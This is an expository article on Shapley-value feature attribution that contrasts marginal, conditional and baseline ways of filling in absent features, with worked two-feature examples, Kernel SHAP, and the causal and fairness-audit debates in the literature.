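# Shapley values and the data manifold: how simulating absent features changes feature attribution

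## How Shapley values share out a prediction, and why absent features must be filled in

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, positive or negative, for its share in that output. One of the most widely used rules for setting these numbers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Applying the rule to a model requires the model's output when only some of the features are known. Most models need a value for every feature, so anyone applying the rule must choose how to fill in the absent ones. That choice affects the attributions, sometimes heavily, and much of the argument over Shapley values in machine learning is about how to make it.

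*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a toy model that predicts the probability of getting a loan from two features, the applicant's gender and credit record. The probability is 0 for a woman with bad credit, 18% for a woman with good credit, 4.5% for a man with bad credit, and 90% for a man with good credit. Half of the applicants are women and half have bad credit, independently of each other, so the average output is about 28.1%. The output for a woman with good credit is 10.1 points below that average, and an attribution must divide this gap between her gender and her credit record.

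Suppose the credit record is revealed first. Given only that the record is good, the expected output is 54%, the average of 18% and 90%, so the record adds 25.9 points to the starting level. Her gender then lowers the output to 18%, a loss of 36 points. In the other order, gender lowers the expected output to 9%, a loss of 19.1 points, and the good record then raises it to 18%, a gain of 9. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages the two, giving −27.6 points for gender and +17.4 for credit. Up to rounding, these add up to the gap between the starting level and her 18%.

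### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's setting is a cooperative game. There is a set $N=\{1,\dots,d\}$ of players, and a value function $v$ that gives, for every coalition $S\subseteq N$, the amount its members could earn by themselves. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds on joining $S$. The fraction in front looks arbitrary until one counts orders. Let the players arrive one at a time, with all $d!$ orders equally likely. The fraction is then the probability that the players ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $S$, since those players can come in $|S|!$ orders and the players behind $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders. So the formula is the same thing as an average over orders of joining:

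$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\bigr],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders and $S_i^R$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the order $R$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in just these terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For three players, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the sum out. Player 1's contribution has weight 1/3 when player 1 comes first, 1/3 when player 1 comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which exactly one other player is already there.

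To explain a prediction, one treats the $d$ features as the players. The explained input is $x$, the single data point whose prediction needs explaining, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The full coalition has the value $f(x)$, the prediction itself. The empty coalition normally has the average prediction as its value. Four axioms then pin the division down:

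- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. In a prediction, they account for the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average output.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, their values are equal.
- Dummy player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i=0$.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two. This is handy for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, because the forest's Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values.

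Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. People who prefer Shapley values to rival attribution methods usually cite this theorem, but it supports less than they tend to claim. The axioms only govern how to divide $v$ once it has been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, pointed out that earlier work had cited the theorem in favour of one particular value function, a choice the theorem does not cover. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently are defining two different games. Each game has exactly one set of Shapley values, which satisfies all four axioms, and the two sets can differ greatly.

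The dummy player axiom is the easiest to misread, because a dummy player is not the same as an unused feature. A dummy player adds nothing to $v(S)$, while an unused feature is one whose value never changes the model's output $f$, whatever the other features are. Under some ways of filling in absent features, an unused feature does add something to $v(S)$, so the axiom does not apply to it. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate Dummy axiom about $f$ itself. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, also warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure, and the two-feature example at the end of this section supports their view.

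### Filling in absent features

A model normally needs a value for every input feature. The linear model $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ cannot be computed without both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a neural network with twenty inputs needs twenty numbers. Some models accept missing values, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most cannot handle arbitrary patterns of them, whereas Shapley's formula needs an output for every possible pattern.

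One way around this is to train a separate model for each coalition, using only the features in that coalition. Lundberg and Lee list an older method of this kind, Shapley regression values. With $d$ features it needs $2^d$ models, over a million for twenty features. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the extra models are unrelated to the original one, so it is odd to call the result an explanation of the original. The usual approach is to keep the one model and supply values for the absent features. Here $\bar S$ denotes the absent features, and $(x_S, z_{\bar S})$ denotes the input that takes its known features from $x$ and the rest from $z$. Three value functions recur in the literature.

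The baseline value function takes all the absent features from one fixed reference input $x'$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

This method runs the model once per coalition and involves no randomness, but its results depend on the choice of baseline $x'$. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros baseline. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender receives a baseline Shapley value of 0. If male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to make the same predictions, the same man's gender receives −10. Using the average input as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but the reference person is then half male and half female. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline can never get any credit, because adding it leaves the input unchanged.

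The marginal value function averages over many replacements, drawn from the data without regard to the known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad X_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S}).$$

In practice, one takes a set of data points, replaces their features in $S$ with those of the explained input, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. The marginal Shapley value is thus the average of the baseline Shapley values over baselines from the data. Because the absent features all come from the same data point, the rule keeps the dependence among them and drops only their dependence on the known features, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains. Cruder variants draw each absent feature separately, or uniformly over its range. Many papers call the marginal version interventional, after an argument that treats setting a model input as a causal intervention.

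The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If the known features include a height of two metres, the conditional version draws the absent weights from those of people that tall. Papers that call the marginal version interventional tend to call the conditional version observational. The conditional version requires much more, because each coalition has its own conditional distribution. Analysts seldom know any of these distributions, so they have to estimate them.

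When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules coincide. Independence means that $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_{\bar S})$ for every coalition $S$, so that

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S}=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=v_{\text{marg}}(S).$$

When the features are independent, the two games are the same and so have the same Shapley values. The loan example didn't require choosing a rule because gender and credit record were independent. Sarpong and Commey add that the two games' Shapley values agree only under independence. This is right as a statement about models in general, but for a particular model and input the values can match even when the features are strongly correlated, as the linear case will show.

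### Realistic data and spliced inputs

Real features are rarely independent, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the consequences geometrically. If a few hidden quantities, say $k$ of them, generate all $d$ features, up to a little noise, then a data point can move in only $k$ directions and still look like data. Realistic points therefore lie on or close to a $k$-dimensional surface in the $d$-dimensional input space, called the data manifold, which is defined by $d-k$ equations. One of the paper's datasets describes abalone, a shellfish, by several lengths and weights. These all increase with the animal's size, so real abalone occupy only a thin region of the space of all combinations of lengths and weights.

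A spliced input combines known features from the explained input with absent features from another data point. The two parts are not chosen to be consistent, so a spliced input will generally break the equations and lie off the manifold. Frye and colleagues show this with a handwritten digit. They keep some scattered pixels, take the rest from other digits, and get images that no longer look like handwriting. In tables of personal data, the spliced features can contradict each other. In the census data of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), for example, the known features can include the marital status "never married" while the values drawn for the absent features include the relationship "husband". The marginal rule runs the model on such inputs and gives their outputs full weight. Filling in absent features from a baseline can also create such inputs. The conditional rule, when computed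 exactly, runs the model only on combinations that occur, which is why Frye and colleagues use the terms off-manifold and on-manifold Shapley values where others say marginal and conditional.

The manifold is an idealisation. When the features are fairly noisy, data are common in one region and become rarer around it, with no sharp surface, so "off-manifold" is a matter of degree.

### SHAP and Kernel SHAP

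Most people who use Shapley values on models use some version of SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their paper is also the source of a lasting confusion. It defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation, and then computes something else, by way of two approximations:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

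The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second that the model is linear. From left to right, the line contains the conditional value function, the marginal one, and the baseline one, which uses the average input as its baseline. In 2017 the marginal expectation was a substitute for the conditional expectation, which was too hard to compute, but it has since become a definition in its own right.

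According to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, the marginal version now dominates the original, the most common software packages compute it, and Lundberg later supported it. Usage still varies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common one, while Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, say that the conditional one has become standard. Each paper cites Lundberg and Lee for the value function it names, and both citations are fair. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "SHAP values" which of the two a study computed, and have to look for the value function.

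Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, handles the two difficulties separately. Aas and colleagues, who restated the method in full, describe it as combining a way to compute Shapley values without summing over every coalition with a simple estimate of $v(S)$.

The first part rests on the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Make a table with one row per coalition. The outcome in each row is $v(S)$, and the predictors are $d$ yes-or-no columns recording which features belong to $S$. Now fit a linear model to the table by weighted least squares, that is, choose $\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d$ to minimise

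$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}k(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact for both. This means that $\phi_0=v(\emptyset)$ and that all the coefficients, including $\phi_0$, sum to $v(N)$. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in 1988.

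So far this saves no work, because the table has $2^d$ rows. But the weights are uneven. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight about 0.0014, seventy times less. Most coalitions are of middling size and hardly affect the fit. Kernel SHAP therefore saves work by sampling coalitions with probabilities that follow the weights and fitting the regression to the sample. The matrix algebra depends only on which coalitions are in the sample, so it can be done once and reused for every prediction.

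The second part fills the outcome column. For each sampled coalition, Kernel SHAP takes $K$ data points from the training set, splices the known features of the explained input into them, and averages the model's outputs:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

This is the marginal value function. Aas and colleagues stress that the method assumes independence only at this step. Anyone who can draw the absent features from their conditional distribution can average over those draws instead and get conditional Shapley values without changing the regression. Neither the regression nor the axioms depend on where the outcome values come from.

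### Two correlated features, worked in full

For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ returns the first of its two features and ignores the second. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The input to be explained is $(1,1)$, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

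Two features make four coalitions. The empty coalition's value is the average prediction, 0. If feature 1 is known, the model's output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so the coalitions $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ both have value 1. The two rules can therefore differ only on the coalition $\{2\}$, whose value is the model's output when we know only that $x_2=1$.

Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ comes from its overall distribution, whose mean is 0. Under the conditional rule, it comes from its distribution among points with $x_2=1$. For jointly normal features, the mean of that distribution is $\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2)$, where $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance. Here the mean is $0+0.9\times(1-0)=0.9$.

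| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0.45 |

The last two rows follow from averaging the two orders. For the marginal rule,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

and for the conditional rule,

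$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45.$$

Kernel SHAP's regression gives the same answer. The two infinite weights force $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. The single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so for the conditional game the regression minimises $(1-\phi_1)^2+(0.9-\phi_2)^2$ under these constraints, which gives $\phi_2=0.45$.

A feature that the model never uses therefore gets nearly half of the credit under the conditional rule and none under the marginal rule. Both columns satisfy the axioms. Feature 2 is a dummy player in the marginal game, so it must get zero, but it is not one in the conditional game, because the expected output rises from 0 to 0.9 when $x_2$ is learned first.

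The value for $\{1\}$ in the marginal column comes from running the model on inputs $(1,X_2)$, with $X_2$ drawn from the whole population. Half of those draws are negative, but only about 2% of real points with $x_1=1$ have a negative second feature. These unrealistic inputs do no harm here because this model ignores $x_2$. A model that used $x_2$ would be making predictions largely from combinations that were rare in its training data.

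Now let the model be any linear function of the two features, $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with correlation $r$. (A constant term would shift every $v(S)$ equally and cancel.) For the marginal rule the absent feature averages to 0, so each feature adds the same amount in both orders, and the values are $b_1x_1$ and $b_2x_2$. For the conditional rule the absent feature averages to $r$ times the known one:

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+b_2\,r\,x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+b_1\,r\,x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=b_1x_1+b_2x_2.$$

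Putting these into the formula for feature 1 gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1+b_2rx_1\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1-b_1rx_2\bigr)=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2),$$

and by the same steps $\phi_2=b_2x_2-\frac r2(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$. The conditional value is the marginal value plus a transfer, and what one feature gains the other loses. Feature 1 picks up half of what it reveals about feature 2's contribution, $\frac r2b_2x_1$, and gives up half of what feature 2 reveals about its own, $\frac r2b_1x_2$. With $b_1=1$, $b_2=0$, $r=0.9$ and the input $(1,1)$, the transfer is −0.45, as in the table.

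The transfer vanishes when $r=0$ and whenever $b_2x_1=b_1x_2$. For example, the model $x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ has the values $(1,1)$ under both rules at any correlation, which is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's "all other cases". As $r$ approaches 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ approach a common value $x$, and each feature's conditional value approaches $\frac12(b_1+b_2)x$. In this limit the features share the credit equally, and the coefficients affect only the total.

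The values are stranger for inputs that go against the correlation. For the model $f=x_1$ at $(1,-1)$, the prediction is still 1, but the conditional values are 1.45 for feature 1 and −0.45 for feature 2. Given only $x_2=-1$, the expected output is −0.9, so feature 2 gets a negative value even though the model doesn't use it. Feature 1 then gets more than 1 to offset it, because the two values must sum to the prediction.

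The standard normal assumption mostly keeps the formulas simple. Features with other means and standard deviations need only rescaling. For a linear model, Aas and colleagues show that $v(S)$ depends on the distribution of the absent features only through its mean, so normality matters only because it makes the conditional mean linear. More features add more terms of the same kind. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. With independent features, both rules give the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. When only the second and third features are correlated, with correlation $r$, the marginal values stay the same. The conditional value of the first feature also stays at 1, but the second becomes $2+\frac r2$ and the third $3-\frac r2$, as the two-feature formula gives.

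## The case for drawing absent features independently

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal expectation is the right definition. Lundberg and Lee had offered it only as an approximation of the conditional expectation, and earlier in 2019 Aas and colleagues had worked on a better approximation, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum considered a step backwards. On their view, the parts of the SHAP software that used the marginal expectation as an approximation had already been computing the right quantity. The method for tree models, however, was designed to estimate the conditional expectation until its developers changed it.

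### Setting an input is an intervention on a program

Their argument starts from the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all influence an outcome $Y$, and are correlated because they share a hidden cause. In cases where $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$, the other two variables will tend to be unusual as well, so the average $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ mixes their influence with that of $X_1$. If someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ by hand, $X_2$ and $X_3$ stay as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(X_1=x_1)$. If $g$ is the average outcome for given values of all three variables, then

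$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_1,X_2,X_3)\bigr],\qquad (X_2,X_3)\sim p(x_2,x_3).$$

The other two variables come from $p(x_2,x_3)$ rather than $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$. The intervention breaks the link between $X_1$ and the other two variables, but $X_2$ and $X_3$ remain correlated.

A trained model is a program, and its inputs cause its output, since changing them changes what the program computes. To distinguish this from causation in the outside world, Janzing and colleagues give each feature two variables. One is the true feature $\tilde X_j$, such as an applicant's actual income. The other is the input $X_j$, the number that goes into the program. Normally the two are equal, but anyone with access to the program can enter a different income without changing the applicant's finances or the other inputs. The causal diagram therefore has an arrow from each true feature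 to its own input and an arrow from each input to the output, but no arrows between inputs.

Now set the inputs in a coalition $S$ to their values in the explained input and leave the rest alone. The absent inputs go on varying as they do in the population, with their usual joint distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=v_{\text{marg}}(S).$$

Here $Y$ is the program's output, not the real-world quantity it predicts. The derivation does not require knowing how the true features affect one another. The formula is the same whether income influences credit history, credit history influences income, or the predicted attribute causes both. This is convenient because analysts rarely have a causal model of their features, but it is also what most critics of the argument object to.

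Janzing and colleagues say that Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 paper, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, already contained all of these ideas, at least implicitly. It describes a program that screens job applicants for a moving company. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated, and the program accepts 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value and finds that the number accepted does not change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. So the program relies on lifting ability, which an employer might be able to defend in court as a business necessity.

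Datta and colleagues also tried this on real data. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict income from census records and arrests from a youth survey, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender hardly affected the usual measures of association. For logistic regression on the income data, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output fell from 0.218 to 0.215, while their own measure of gender's influence fell from 0.036 to exactly 0.

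To explain individual decisions, they used the Shapley values of a game in which a coalition's value is the average change in the output from randomising its features, which is $v_{\text{marg}}(N)-v_{\text{marg}}(N\setminus S)$ in the notation above. These equal the Shapley values of the marginal game, because reversing an order in which features are randomised one by one gives an order in which they are revealed.

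Sundararajan and Najmi describe this method as drawing each replaced feature separately, but Datta and colleagues define it as drawing the replaced features together from their joint distribution. The causal argument supports only the joint draw. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $x_1x_2$ and its two features are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 with joint draws but 0.25 with separate draws. At the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1, the attributions therefore sum to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate draws.

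### An unused feature that gets half the credit

Janzing and colleagues argue against the conditional rule with an extreme case of the correlated features in the previous section. Two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. At the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 0.5.

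| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional rule, learning that $x_2=1$ settles that $x_1=1$ too, so feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes last:

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

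At the input $(0,0)$ its value is −0.25. The model never reads it in either case.

As Janzing and colleagues explain, this does not break Shapley's dummy player axiom, because the axiom is about $v$, not $f$, and knowing feature 2 alone raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. They object that people who explain a model care about whether $f$ depends on a feature, and the axiom alone guarantees nothing about that. Under the marginal rule, the axiom does guarantee that $\phi_i$ is zero if $f$ ignores feature $i$, because fixing $x_i$ then leaves the output the same for every draw of the other features, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$.

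How worrying the example is depends on whether two models count as the same when they agree on every input that can occur, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do. The conditional rule gives both models the values $(0.25,0.25)$, while the marginal rule gives $(0.5,0)$ for $x_1$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $x_2$. The marginal values differ only because the rule runs the models on the input $(0,1)$, which never occurs. The marginal values are right for an auditor who wants to know which column of a table a program reads, but someone who only cares how the model behaves on real data has no difference to explain.

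### Axioms about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi also reject the conditional rule, but they argue from axioms. Their Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for every feature that $f$ does not use. They are concerned with fairness audits, where conditional values can lead an auditor to think that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the ten measurements got a coefficient of zero. These seven still received credit under conditional values, but none under baseline values. Some of that credit may come from a crude estimate, since their simplest version averages only over patients who match the explained patient exactly on the known features, and few do.

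Under another of their axioms, Demand Monotonicity, raising a feature should not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Conditional Shapley values can violate this. Suppose the model is $100x+y$ and the population is split equally between the points $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The conditional value of $y$ is about 16.1 for the input $(1,0)$ and −7.9 for $(1,1)$, so raising $y$ lowers its attribution by 24 even though it raises the output by 1. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$, so learning that $y=0$ raises the expected output. A reader of these attributions could easily conclude that raising $y$ lowers the model's output.

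They also say the conditional rule fails Linearity, but this charge is weaker. In their example, the point $(5,5)$ is very rare and the rest of the data are split between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. At $(5,5)$, $y$ gets 22.5 for the model $y^2$, 0 for the model $x$, and 13.25 for their sum. But the 22.5 comes from treating $y$ as the only player in the game for $y^2$. If both features are players in every game, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25. For a fixed set of players, the conditional expectation is linear in $f$, so the Shapley values are too.

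Sundararajan and Najmi favour baseline values. They prove a theorem about the model itself, that baseline values are the only attribution method satisfying Efficiency, Linearity, Dummy, Symmetry, Demand Monotonicity and Affine Scale Invariance. The last of these requires that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit not affect the attributions. The proof shifts the baseline to zero and writes the model as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, for which economists had already proved the rule unique.

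This theorem covers what Shapley's left out, but the method it selects still depends on which axioms one prefers. If Proportionality replaces Demand Monotonicity, the unique method is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi call the integrated gradients values "a bit more principled".

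They also see the choice of baseline as an advantage. Someone refused a loan can do little with an explanation based on their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over baselines drawn from the data, which is the marginal rule.

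Sundararajan and Najmi's one objection to drawing absent features independently is that it can give unequal credit to two features that have equal values and that the model treats alike. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, with independent features that take the values 1 and 2. Feature 1 is 2 with probability $p$ and feature 2 is 2 with probability $q$. At the input $(2,2)$ the features get $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ unless $p=q$. The conditional rule gives the same result because the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credit should differ. If $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, a 2 is ordinary for feature 1 and rare for feature 2, so feature 2 has more to do with the output being above average. This seems right if the question is why the output differs from the average. With a single baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi require equal credit only when the two features have equal baseline values.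 The natural counterpart for many baselines is to require it only when their distribution treats the features alike.

### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules numerically on linear models, taking the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $b_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one set of tests, they drew normally distributed features with a random covariance matrix, random coefficients and a random input to explain, and repeated this 1,000 times. They fixed one coefficient at zero in the tests with three features, and three coefficients in the tests with ten. The marginal values came closer to this contribution in both cases, and were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

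Their test on real data used smartphone sensor readings of people's movements, with 561 features and 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They estimated the conditional expectations with a method from Aas and colleagues that gives more weight to data points similar to the input being explained. The marginal values were again closer.

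They could hardly have been otherwise. In a linear model, adding feature $j$ to any coalition under the marginal rule replaces its mean with its actual value and changes nothing else, so

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S\cup\{j\})-v_{\text{marg}}(S)=b_j\bigl(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr)$$

for every $S$. An average of identical numbers is that number. The yardstick is therefore the marginal Shapley value itself, and the errors that remain for the marginal rule come from estimating means from a finite sample. For a feature with a zero coefficient even those vanish. The errors of the conditional rule are, apart from estimation error, the transfers of credit between correlated features derived in the previous section. The experiment shows that these transfers can be large. It can't show that they are mistakes, because anyone who favours the conditional rule would reject the yardstick.

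In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues ran a test that looks more independent. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them to their means, one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. A better explanation should lower the odds faster, and the marginal ranking lowered them much faster than the conditional one.

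But a logistic regression is linear in the log odds. Resetting feature $j$ to its mean lowers them by $b_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, its marginal Shapley value on that scale. Resetting features in order of marginal value therefore makes the largest available reduction at every step, and no other ranking can lower the log odds further in the same number of resets. For example, let the log odds be $x_1+0.3x_3$, where all features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an unused feature $x_2$ has correlation 0.9 with $x_1$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. At $(1,1,1)$ the marginal values are 1, 0 and 0.3, and the conditional values are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3. After two resets, the marginal ranking has lowered the log odds by 1.3. The conditional ranking has lowered them by only 1, because it resets the unused $x_2$ second. Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. They recommend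 the marginal rule for questions about a particular model, such as a bank's, but not for questions about the process that generated the data.

A fairer test would use a nonlinear model and a measure of success that neither rule satisfies automatically. The two tests do confirm that marginal values predict what happens when someone changes one input of a linear model and holds the others fixed, which is useful to anyone who plans to make such changes.

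### Disputes over the causal reading

The argument quickly changed practice. A co-author of the original SHAP paper wrote on the project's GitHub page that causal inference can justify breaking the dependence between features without assuming that they are independent, and referred readers to Janzing and colleagues for details. According to the current SHAP documentation, the "interventional" option for tree models handles dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference".

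In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) goes further and calls the conditional rule fundamentally unsound. Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2. One way to credit causes is to reveal feature 1 first, giving it $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$ and leaving the rest to feature 2. If feature 2 is the cause, it is revealed first instead. The conditional Shapley values are the average of the two results, so Rozenfeld concludes that the rule treats each of two correlated features as a cause of the other, confusing correlation with causation. He regards the marginal rule's problems with unrealistic inputs as merely practical.

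The algebra is correct, but it is only Shapley's average over orders, which holds for any value function, including the marginal one. The causal error appears only if revealing a feature means intervening on it. People who use the conditional rule can reply that revealing a feature means learning its value, and that learning someone's height changes what weight one should expect. Rozenfeld's conclusion thus depends on his premise that explanation is always about causes. By contrast, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) holds that the conditional rule is the relevant one when people ask which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what intervening on them would do.

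Other critics accept that explanations should be causal, but reject the separation of inputs from true features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that this separation removes every indirect effect. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, marginal values give a 13-degree day the same explanation in winter and autumn, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) objects more broadly that marginal and conditional values both ignore the causal structure of the real world, so conclusions drawn from them do not reliably apply to it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats the marginal rule as a special case of a more general interventional rule, the case in which the inputs do not affect each other.

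Janzing and colleagues could answer that the bicycle program does the same thing on both days. Their derivation is sound for a program, because anyone can type in any combination of inputs, but it doesn't extend to the people and things that the inputs describe. Loan applicants, for instance, can't edit one cell of the bank's table. They can earn more or borrow less, and either might change several cells at once. The LendingClub test measures the effect of editing cells, so even its sensible-looking advice to applicants relies on an assumption about the real world that the causal argument was designed to avoid.

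Proxies are also in dispute. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask whether a feature that the model ignores should get credit when it is closely correlated with one that the model uses. They cite redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood instead of by race. An audit with marginal values would give race no credit if race were not an input. In 2016, Datta and colleagues had partly answered this by keeping the interventions but changing the output being explained. They measured each input's influence on the gap in outcomes between men and women, rather than on one person's classification. In the census data, marital status influenced this gap more than gender did. An auditor can therefore look for proxies without the conditional rule, provided the dataset records the protected attribute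 and the auditor thinks to ask about it.

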